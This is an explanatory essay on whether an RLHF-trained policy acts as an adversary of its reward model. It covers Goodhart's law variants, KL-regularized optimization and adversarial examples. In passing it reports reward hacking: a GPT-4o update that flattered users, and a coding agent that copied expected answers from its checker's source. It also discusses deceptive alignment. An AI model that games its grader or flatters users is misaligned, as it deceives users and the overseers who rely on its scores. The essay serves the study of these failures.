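# Is a policy trained by RLHF an adversary of its reward model?

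## How RLHF trains a policy against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a formula for a good response, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. Because people are too slow and expensive to judge every response during training, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and scores responses in their place.

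A well-known fault of this substitution is that training can produce responses that the reward model scores highly but people judge to be bad. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything a user said. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Part of the training signal came from a reward model for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the offline benchmark results had looked good.

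Writers often describe such failures in the language of conflict. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that the model being trained "may exploit" the weaknesses of a poor reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write of language models exploiting "adversarial examples", roughly inputs on which a network makes bad errors. Other researchers reply that the process contains no adversary, only an algorithm that increases a score, which measures the goal imperfectly. Much of the disagreement depends on what information each part of the training process has.

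Goodhart's law is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". In RLHF the measure is the reward model's score, and training makes it the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the law to RLHF using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy, which has four types, including "adversarial".

### The training loop

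In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is already a policy because, given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions, called the starting policy π₀, and changes its weights.

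In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described an RLHF loop that later work largely kept. They sampled four responses to each prompt and asked people to pick the best rather than score each one, because people could not score consistently in early trials. For continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough. For summarizing articles, they used 60,000.

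The reward model learns from these choices. It is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, r(x, y). With pairs of responses, the usual loss for one comparison is

−log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training lowers this loss by pushing the two scores apart in the direction of the human choice. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, only differences matter here, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The comparisons also cover only the sort of response that some earlier model tended to write. For anything else the score is an extrapolation, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that a policy far from its starting point would put the reward model in that position. Their remedy was to keep gathering human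 choices on the policy's new responses and to retrain the reward model during the run.

Reinforcement learning then repeats a three-step cycle. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each response, and a training algorithm, called the update rule, adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ziegler and colleagues ran this for two million responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, the reward model likewise gives a single score at the end of each response.

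Researchers who study how this goes wrong need two scores for each response. The proxy score comes from the reward model. The gold score is the one the experiment treats as the truth, and it can come from new human ratings or, to save money, from a second, larger reward model. Gao and colleagues used a second reward model. Overoptimization is training past the point where the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

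### One policy-gradient step

The update rules in common use for RLHF belong to a family called policy-gradient methods. In its simplest form, one step for one sampled response is

θ ← θ + α · ( r(x, y) − b ) · ∇ log π(y|x).

Here θ stands for the policy's weights and α is a small step size. The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in weight space that makes this response more probable. The term in brackets is a number, the score minus a baseline b, which is often the average score of other responses. The update makes a response more probable if its score is above the baseline and less probable if its score is below it.

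The step follows from the goal of raising the expected score, Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), summed over all responses y. The gradient of this sum is Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y|x). Since ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, the gradient is the average of r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy, so it can be estimated from a batch of samples. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

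The update rule uses only the reward model's scores for the responses the policy produced. It doesn't use the reward model's derivatives, how the reward model arrived at those scores, or what it would have scored other responses. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early RLHF systems, adds a limit on the size of each change and another network that predicts scores to provide a better baseline. PPO also receives only scores from the reward model.

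The policy network's input is the prompt and the tokens written so far. It does not receive the reward model's weights. In standard RLHF it does not receive the score either, because the score arrives after the response is complete and goes to the update rule. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes the central argument that reward is a means of selecting parameters and that the model never "sees" it. Some designs, such as decision transformers, do take a target reward as part of their input.

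Over thousands of updates, the policy's weights pick up some information about the reward model. For example, if the policy has learned to write long answers because they scored well, that habit reflects how the reward model scores length. The language model may also have learned about reward models and graders from text it was trained on before RLHF. But the update rule can reinforce high-scoring habits without teaching the policy to predict the score and use that prediction to choose its words.

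### What "policy optimizer" can refer to

People arguing about whether "the optimizer" is an adversary often use the term for different things. One is the update rule, which literally optimizes the proxy score because engineers wrote it to do so. But it is a short piece of arithmetic, and its only outputs are changes to the policy's weights.

Another is the policy during training, which is a series of slightly different networks, one after each update. These networks write the responses that the reward model scores. Those responses are the search's only candidates, because the update rule can reinforce only what some version of the policy has written. Whether any of these networks is itself searching for a high score is a separate question.

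People also use "policy" to mean the finished model that answers users. Its weights no longer change, and no reward model is present unless the developer adds one. Training maximized a score, but that does not settle what the model pursues, if it pursues anything. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* illustrates this with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues on CoinRun, a simple video game. The training levels always had a coin at the right-hand end, and the agent earned its reward by reaching the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. During training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the reward equally well, and the agent had learned to go right.

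In what follows, "policy" means the network and "update rule" means the algorithm that changes it.

### KL divergence and best-of-n

Without some restraint, the policy that maximizes the expected score puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they note that it would happen even with a perfect reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

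KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The measure is lopsided, so that it costs a great deal to put probability on a response that π₀ almost never gave and rather little to stop giving one that was common. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty, among them that it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid.

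Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The policy's weights don't change, but the selected responses follow a new distribution, tilted towards high scores. Gao and colleagues give this distribution's KL divergence from the starting policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. They advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimized, because reinforcement learning increased KL far more than best-of-n did in their experiments, and a policy can also drift in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

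### A toy case with three responses

With a KL penalty of strength λ, the training goal is to maximize the expected proxy score minus λ · KL(π‖π₀). Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible policy has a closed form (they write β for λ):

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( proxy(y) / λ ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is short. If π* is the policy on the right-hand side, the goal works out as λ log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that the same formula covers training on checkable rewards, such as whether an answer in mathematics is correct. Only the source of the score differs.

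Suppose that a prompt has just three possible responses. A good one has a starting probability of 0.50, a proxy score of 1 and a gold score of 1. A dull one has a probability of 0.499 and scores 0 on both. A flawed one has a probability of 0.001 and a gold score of −2, but the reward model gives it 10. The formula then yields these policies:

| λ | P(good) | P(dull) | P(flawed) | Expected proxy | Expected gold | KL (nats) |
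|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.570 | 0.407 | 0.023 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.339 | 0.101 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.021 | 0.922 | 9.28 | −1.79 | 6.11 |

For λ = 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.50 × e = 1.36, 0.499 × 1 = 0.499 and 0.001 × e¹⁰ = 22.03. Dividing each by their sum, 23.88, gives the last row. As the penalty weakens, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises slightly to a peak of about 0.54 near λ = 4 and then collapses.

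The policy-gradient step explains this order of events. Before training, the average proxy score is 0.51. With that as the baseline, the average push on each response is its probability times the difference between its score and 0.51. This is +0.245 for the good response, −0.254 for the dull one and only +0.009 for the flawed one. The early updates thus mostly move probability from dull to good, which is a real improvement. The flawed response gains slowly because it is rare. A batch of 512, the size that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarization, has about a 60 percent chance of not containing it. Over two million samples, though, it would appear some 2,000 times even at its starting rate, and it receives a large score each time. Once its probability reaches 0.10, as in the row for λ = 2, the average proxy score is 1.57. A good response now scores below average, so without the penalty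 the next update would make good responses less probable.

Best-of-n produces the same result without changing the policy. With n = 10, the candidates nearly always include a good response and rarely a flawed one, and the expected gold score is 0.97. With n = 1,000, the candidates include at least one flawed response 63 percent of the time, the reward model scores it highest whenever it appears, and the expected gold score is −0.90.

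The formula uses only the starting probabilities, the proxy scores and λ. It doesn't use the gold score, so nothing in it represents the reward model's weakness. If the flawed response really deserved its 10, the formula would give the same policy, with 0.92 of the probability in the same place. The toy policy also can't represent the reward model, because it consists of only three probabilities. A large language model has billions of weights, and some of them could come to represent the reward model.

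## What adversarial Goodhart meant when it was defined

Gao and colleagues describe adversarial Goodhart as the policy actively manipulating the proxy. The term predates its use in RLHF and first described a conflict between two parties. Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as one of four types of Goodhart failure in a December 2017 blog post. According to the summary in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), anyone who optimizes a proxy gives adversaries an incentive to correlate their own goal with it, which destroys the proxy's correlation with the original goal.

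A few months later, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018; revised February 2019) treated the types at greater length, giving them simple mathematical models and splitting three of the four into subtypes. In its short definition of adversarial Goodhart, the metric fails because of an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. "Regulator" is a technical term here, and how the definition applies depends heavily on who fills that role.

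### The regulator, its goal and its metric

Manheim and Garrabrant begin with a single actor, the regulator, that influences a system with many possible states. The regulator's true goal G gives every state s a value G(s). The regulator doesn't know enough to act on G directly, so it acts on a metric M(s). In the simplest case, it sets a threshold c and allows only the states with M(s) ≥ c. A Goodhart effect happens when optimization breaks down the statistical relationship between the metric and the optimizer's intended goal.

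RLHF fits this one-actor description fairly well. The states are possible responses, the regulator is the developer, G is the quality that people would see in a response, and M is the reward model's score. Training doesn't apply a threshold, but in a footnote Manheim and Garrabrant allow for other kinds of selection, including a regulator that shifts the probabilities of states towards a preferred region. Their example is evolution, in which the states selected in one generation produce the likely states of the next. A policy-gradient update shifts the probabilities of responses in a similar way. The optimizer who intends the goal must be the developer, because the update rule has no intentions. The policy isn't an actor at this stage, because it is the probability distribution that the developer is shifting.

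### Three failures that need only one actor

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, a state with a high metric probably has both a high G and a large positive error. When G and the error are independent standard normal variables, expected G rises only half as fast as the metric, so a state with a metric of 4 has an expected G of 2. This happens with any inexact metric. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), which restates the four types, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It also describes this type as seemingly the easiest to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected error.

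Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches states where the old relationship no longer holds. The regulator may have learned a simplified relationship from ordinary states, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Or the relationship may have been correct for ordinary states while a different one applies further out, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. They call this a change in regime. MIRI's example of extremal Goodhart is the tallest person on record, who needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. A reward model that scores responses unlike any in its comparison data is at risk of model insufficiency.

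In causal Goodhart, the regulator intervenes in the system as well as selecting among states, and the intervention changes how the metric and the goal are related. A regulator might use a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, and then build so many that they slow the wind. The regulator can also set the metric directly, as when a teacher changes students' grades. Manheim and Garrabrant add in a footnote that this example treats the teacher as the regulator, and that they count it as a different case if the teacher is an agent working under someone else's metric. The same act can therefore be a different type of Goodhart depending on the role of whoever does it, and people disagree about which role the policy has in RLHF.

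### Adversarial misalignment and the Campbell model

Adversarial Goodhart covers systems with more than one actor. In one family of cases, adversarial misalignment, the agent acts independently and the regulator is unaware of its goals or not wary enough of them. The agent knows that the regulator will select on the metric M and applies its own selection accordingly. It can push the system into extreme states, increase the regressional error, or change a cause. The statistical mechanism is therefore always one of the other three types (regressional, extremal or causal), and "adversarial" refers to who triggered it.

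Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, later gave a real example from electricity markets that set prices by a known optimization procedure. An owner of power lines or power plants can schedule maintenance to move prices in its own favour, as the energy company Enron legally did. The owner can plan this because it knows how the market will respond.

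The 2018 model of adversarial misalignment takes its name from Campbell's law, which holds that an indicator becomes more open to corruption the more people use it for decisions. With subscripts R for the regulator and A for the agent, it is

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X.

Here X is the error in the regulator's metric. The agent chooses its own metric M_A after seeing M_R. Selecting for a high M_A favours states in which G_A and X are both positive or both negative. When the regulator later selects for a high M_R, it removes most of the states with a negative X, so the remaining states tend to have a high G_A.

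Manheim and Garrabrant give no numbers, but the model is easy to work through if G_R, G_A and X are independent standard normal variables. The agent first discards every state with M_A ≤ 0, and the regulator then keeps the remaining states with M_R ≥ 2.

The agent's filter alone leaves the average of G_A at 0, because G_A is positive in half of the surviving states and negative in the other half. The regulator's selection alone also leaves the average at 0, because G_A is unrelated to M_R. After both, X is positive in 96.1 percent of the remaining states and negative in 3.9 percent, and G_A has the same sign as X. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or 0.798, so the average of G_A becomes 0.798 × (0.961 − 0.039) = 0.735.

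The average M_R among the selected states is 2.64, and G_R and X contribute equally to it, so the average G_R is 1.32, the same as it would be without the agent. The filter leaves the regulator with fewer states to choose from, but it removes half of the states at every value of X, so the distributions of X and G_R stay the same.

A stricter filter does harm the regulator. If the agent keeps only states with M_A above 1, its average rises to 1.25 and the regulator's drops to 1.01. A product above 1 is much more likely when X is large, so error makes up more of each high score.

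| States the agent keeps | Average G_A after the regulator selects M_R ≥ 2 | Average G_R after the same selection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1.32 |
| M_A > 0 | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| M_A > 1 | 1.25 | 1.01 |

Manheim and Garrabrant write that if X is normal with mean μ, the correlation between G_A and M_A is zero over all states and becomes positive among the states the regulator selects. The correlation over all states is zero only if μ = 0, because when G_A and X are independent, the covariance of G_A and G_A · X is μ times the variance of G_A. With μ = 0 the claim is right, and in the example above the regulator's selection alone raises the correlation from 0 to 0.87. Manheim later called the agent's metric "a purely parasitic choice", since it is no use to the agent until the regulator selects.

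### Cobra effects

In the other family of cases the regulator gives an agent an incentive and lets the agent's actions do the optimizing. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a story about colonial India that they treat as possibly untrue. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them for the money. There ended up being more cobras than before. The equation for the agent's goal is

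new goal = old goal + M_R.

The people in the story kept whatever aims they already had, and the reward added one more, which was to hand in dead cobras.

In a normal cobra effect, the agent raises the metric by changing one of its causes, Y, which the regulator had not observed or had assumed was constant. In the cobra story, Y is breeding. The authorities had assumed that dead cobras came from the wild, in which case each one meant one fewer live cobra.

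In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent has the same modified goal but selects among states for a high M_R instead of intervening on the causes. This selection produces an extremal failure or makes a regressional one worse. For example, a hospital paid according to its patients' survival rate could admit only people likely to survive anyway. It would not have changed anyone's health or tampered with the records, but its survival rate would no longer reflect the quality of its care.

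### Which conditions each subtype needs

These definitions describe an agent that is separate from the regulator, has its own goal, knows the metric, and applies selection pressure. Not every subtype requires all four conditions.

| Subtype | Separate agent | Own goal | Knowledge of the metric | How the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial misalignment in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selects states or changes causes |
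| Campbell's law model | Yes | Yes | Yes, before it chooses its own metric | Selects states |
| Normal cobra effect | Yes | Yes, with M_R added | Not part of the definition | Changes causes |
| Non-causal cobra effect | Yes | Yes, with M_R added | Not part of the definition | Selects states |

The cobra effects have no explicit condition about knowledge. An agent that pursues M_R still needs some way to tell which actions raise it, but trial and error might be enough. A normal cobra effect also involves an intervention instead of selection. Every subtype requires a separate agent with a goal, so a failure that lacks either the agent or the goal is not adversarial Goodhart as Manheim and Garrabrant defined it.

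### Testing RLHF against the definitions

The order of moves in RLHF fits the Campbell model, since the policy writes responses before the update rule selects among them. To act as the agent in that model, the policy would need a goal of its own and some information about where the reward model errs, and it would have to favour responses in which the error aligns with that goal. The toy policy with three responses had neither the goal nor the information, and its flawed response took over without advancing any second goal. A rise in G_A is the mark of the Campbell model, so a falling gold score is not evidence of it.

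A normal cobra effect requires an overlooked cause, and RLHF has many possible ones. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew was trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which presumably depend on how flattering a response is as well as how good it is. If earlier models' responses did not vary much in flattery, a developer could easily overlook its effect on ratings, and training could then raise the ratings by making responses more flattering. The causal diagram is the same as Manheim and Garrabrant's, but in their version an agent finds the cause and changes it to raise the metric. In RLHF, the update rule reinforces whichever flattering responses the policy happened to produce, which can raise the ratings even if no agent has found the cause.

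The non-causal cobra effect is the closest fit. Training adds the reward model's score to the tendencies the policy already had, and the failure comes from selection among responses, with no change to how the reward model computes its scores. Even the mathematics looks similar. Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + proxy(y)/λ − log Z.

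Apart from the constant log Z, this is an old term, log π₀, plus a multiple of the metric. log π₀ measures how probable each response was, and a response can be probable for reasons unrelated to wanting, such as how often similar text appeared in the training data. The formula would have the same form as the equation for the agent's new goal if log π₀ instead measured how much the policy wanted to give each response.

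Whether the definition fits RLHF therefore depends on whether the policy is an agent with a goal. If it isn't, it is a tool the regulator uses for selection, and its failures are of the types that involve only one actor, mostly extremal Goodhart. The people in the cobra story had goals before the authorities offered a reward, and they could have ignored the offer. An RLHF update, by contrast, changes the policy's weights whether or not anything in the policy favours a high score. But Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regulator modifies the agent's goal "usually via an incentive", which allows for modifying it directly. If a policy did have goals, training might modify them in this way.

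Even then, the equation holds only if the agent adopts the metric as part of its goal. The CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A policy could likewise acquire a goal that is neither its old goal nor a combination of that goal and the score.

If the policy's old goal makes no difference, both readings predict the same gold scores, because a non-causal cobra effect works through extremal and regressional failures. Their predictions differ when several responses have the same proxy score. Under the KL formula, these responses keep the relative probabilities they had before training. An agent with a goal of its own would shift probability towards those that advanced that goal.

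### Manheim's work on several agents

In *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, from September 2018, Manheim repeated the paper's adversarial subtypes but noted that the list was probably incomplete and "focuses far too much on the Agent-Regulator framing". He proposed five ways several agents can cause optimization to fail, and said he was unsure whether his own list was complete or free of overlaps.

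In an earlier essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (March 2018), Manheim instead considers a regulator that might be a machine-learning system, and warns about letting it pursue a metric in a complex environment without restricting its methods. If the trained system is itself the regulator, there is no separate agent and the failure is not adversarial. The essay treats regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of overoptimization, which developers should be able to limit by restraining the optimization or keeping the metric adaptive. Ziegler and colleagues keep the metric adaptive in this sense by retraining the reward model on new human choices.

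In 2019, Manheim drew a sharper division between single-agent and multi-agent failures. He listed reward hacking and Goodhart's law among the failures that occur when a single agent optimizes a complex system. His examples included a program that returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted, and a robot that moved a table instead of the object on it. Although these systems exploited flaws in their objectives, he classed their failures as single-agent. He reserved the multi-agent category for cases in which one agent's actions cause another's optimization to go wrong.

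His new category of adversarial optimization requires the opponent to know more than the 2018 definitions required. The opponent has a model of its victim and uses it to select cases in which the victim will do badly. In one of his examples, the victim wants a quantity x to be high and the opponent wants it to be low. The victim sees only a noisy reading of x, and the amount of noise depends on a second variable. The opponent can see both the reading and that variable, so it can steer the victim towards cases where the reading is least reliable. A policy could do this to a reward model only if it had some information about which of its responses the reward model would misjudge.

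Another category, accidental steering, has no such requirement. Agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and together they cause an ordinary overoptimization failure. Manheim mentions two simple pricing programs on Amazon whose interaction drove the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Neither program had a model of the other, and neither was hostile. If a policy without a model of its reward model counts as an agent at all, accidental steering describes its part in overoptimization better than adversarial optimization does. The 2019 paper also no longer gives cobra effects their own category. Incentives can create or magnify any of the other failures.

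Manheim's cases also exclude agents that are strongly boxed, meaning cut off from the wider world, and agents that only answer questions. A policy in text-only RLHF nearly fits both exclusions because it does little except write responses for a reward model to score, and this is another obstacle to a multi-agent reading. A policy trained to run programs or use the web has many more ways to act on the system that evaluates it.

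### Where reward hacking goes in the taxonomy

Safety researchers have tried matching the taxonomy to another classification of AI failures. They put specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended, under extremal Goodhart. Their example is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled through the same reward blocks instead of following the track. They put tampering with the reward function under causal Goodhart, and deceptive alignment under adversarial Goodhart. In deceptive alignment, a trained model has its own goal and behaves as its developers want because doing so serves that goal.

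On this mapping, standard overoptimization in RLHF is in the same category as the boat example. Training has found responses in a region where the score is high but wrong, which doesn't require a hidden goal. However, the researchers had trouble placing adversarial Goodhart as a whole, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the true objective and the proxy.

Their difficulty reflects a feature of the taxonomy that other readers have criticized. Three of the types are statistical or causal accounts of how a metric fails, while the fourth is defined by the presence of agents, so it is hard to show that the types are mutually exclusive or exhaustive. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the taxonomy with separating the cases but not with fully formalizing the law. For RLHF, the criticism means that "extremal or adversarial?" is a poorly posed question.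 A run can be extremal because the reward model is extrapolating and also adversarial because an agent with its own goal caused the extrapolation, so evidence that a run is extremal is not evidence that it isn't adversarial.

Some recent papers avoid the problem by leaving out the agent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the taxonomy as separating harmless drift of a proxy from "optimization that seeks the gap", and concludes from the wider literature that the gap is a property of the proxy and does not depend on the optimizer's intent. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) defines adversarial Goodhart as an optimizer actively exploiting the gap between the proxy and the true objective.

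Belenky and colleagues apply the definition to two different cases. In the first, an AI agent working on a programming task reads the source code of the program that checks its work and copies out the expected answers. The agent has learned about the metric and used that knowledge, which meets the condition that RLHF policies most often lack, although it may have no goal beyond passing the check. In the second, RLHF has made a model agreeable, so it goes along with ambiguous requests when it should push back. Belenky and colleagues write that the training signal "itself acts as the adversary" in this case. The training signal is the regulator's metric in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, so this usage makes the metric the adversary and requires no second agent.

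## What an adversarial example is, for a classifier and for a reward model

Korbak and colleagues write about language models exploiting adversarial examples, a term that comes from image recognition and is older than "adversarial Goodhart." An adversarial example is an input to a model, whereas adversarial Goodhart is a conflict between parties. Researchers use "adversarial example" in at least three senses, and a bad response that RLHF reinforces can fit one but not the others.

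### Where the term comes from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for images that they had altered very slightly. They started with an image x that a network f classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

where x + r must still be a valid image. They solved this approximately with a standard optimization method. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, changes that people could hardly see turned photographs of various things into "ostriches".

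Random changes were far less effective than optimized ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Much smaller optimized changes reduced its accuracy to zero. The researchers described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Many of their examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

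Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and offered an explanation. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and the weights all have size m but may be positive or negative. Changing each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by 784εm. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by only about 28εm. Many tiny changes can therefore have a large effect, but only if something coordinates them.

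Their fast gradient sign method does this for a neural network in one step. It computes how the training loss J would change with each pixel, and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

change = ε · sign(∇ₓ J).

For a simple model that told 3s from 7s, this raised the error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

### By error, by search or by intent

One definition requires only that the model be wrong. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image x for which f(x) ≠ o(x), where f is the classifier and o is an oracle that stands for human judgement. Taken literally, this includes every ordinary mistake on a test set. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a contest between attackers and defenders,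 also requires that the classifier be confident in its wrong label and that all the human judges agree on the right one.

The error definition covers unaltered photographs that a classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 such photographs in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. To find dragonflies, for instance, they downloaded 81,413 photographs from the website iNaturalist and removed those that a ResNet-50 classifier recognized, which left 8,925. After a further filter for variety, they picked 80 by hand. A different classifier was right on about 2 percent of the whole collection, and the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90 percent.

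A second definition depends on how someone found the input. Szegedy and colleagues described finding their perturbations "by optimizing the input to maximize the prediction error". Their definition mentions no attacker, and they were studying how networks behave. A photograph can meet the error definition as soon as someone takes it, but it meets the search definition only after someone selects it because it fools a model. The filtering by Hendrycks and colleagues resembles best-of-n because it keeps the candidates that meet a criterion and alters none of them. But their filter used the true labels to select for errors directly, while best-of-n selects for a high score.

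The third definition is based on the attacker's purpose. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that the literature has no consistent definition and adopt one that covers inputs "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Under this definition, an adversary must have supplied the input, but the input need not have any special properties.

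The US standards agency NIST is close to this position. The glossary of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified testing sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, and doesn't mention an attacker. But the taxonomy is about attacks, and it excludes flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use".

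Real attackers often succeed without optimization. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake pages that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. These pages clearly meet the intent definition, but they meet the search definition only if it includes a person trying things by hand.

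### What an attacker can change and find out

Early work considered only small perturbations, which are convenient because researchers can assume that an image nearly identical to a labelled one has the same label. Song and colleagues instead generated whole images from scratch, so they had to pay five people to label each one. These images could get around defences that guard only against small changes. One digit classifier had a mathematical guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, would fool it at most 5.8 percent of the time. Of the digits that Song and colleagues generated to fool it, people confirmed that it had misclassified 88.8 percent.

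Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom an attacker may have in choosing an input. The strictest allows only changes that nobody can detect. Other attackers must preserve the content, as when someone streams a pirated boxing match that viewers still want to watch. Some need only avoid suspicion. Spammers can send anything that delivers their advertisement, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes and could not find a compelling one.

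Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access they have the model's weights and can compute gradients, as the fast gradient sign method requires. In a black-box attack they don't have the weights, but they may be able to submit inputs and see the model's scores or final decisions. Without any queries, they can build adversarial examples against a substitute model and hope that these also fool the target. The levels have rough counterparts in RLHF:

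| Access | What the attacker can use | Counterpart in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights and gradients | None in the standard method |
| Black-box, with scores | The model's score for each submitted input | The update rule |
| Black-box, with decisions | Only the model's final choice | An update rule that learns only which response won |
| Black-box, without queries | A substitute model | A policy that uses what it learned about graders elsewhere |

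Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while Ziegler and colleagues sent two million responses to the reward model in their training run.

The order of moves also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must move first, because the defender can then train on the attacker's inputs. In RLHF with a fixed reward model, the order is reversed. The reward model is trained before the run, and policy updates can uncover its errors throughout the run. Retraining the reward model during the run, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives the defender another move.

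### A definition for reward models

A classifier's label is right or wrong, but a reward model's score can be wrong by any amount. The error definition therefore needs a threshold. It also needs a comparison, because overrating a response does little harm if better responses still score higher. For a reward model, then, an adversarial example is a prompt x and a response y whose proxy score exceeds its gold score by a stated margin m, and which outscores a reference response that is in fact better:

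proxy(x, y) − gold(x, y) ≥ m,

proxy(x, y) > proxy(x, y_ref), and gold(x, y) < gold(x, y_ref).

The reference can be a typical response from the starting policy or an answer from a stronger model. The proxy and gold scores must also be on a common scale, because adding a constant to every proxy score would change the gap between them, even though it is harmless in training.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use the second line alone as their basic criterion for a successful attack, but they found that similar responses could meet it by chance. Ordinary noise is enough to explain this. If the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error are both standard normal, the proxy puts a quarter of random pairs in the wrong order.

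Their stricter criterion drops the reference response and standardizes each score against responses from the starting policy. The proxy score must be above average, and the gold score must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. They describe this as the bottom 5 percent, although for a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5 percent. An older attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded on 18.8 percent of their test prompts by the basic criterion and on none by the stricter one.

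Fixed thresholds are another option when both scores have a natural scale. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study of coding tasks, counts a solution as a hack if it scores at or above one threshold on the tests used in training and at or below another on a better set of tests.

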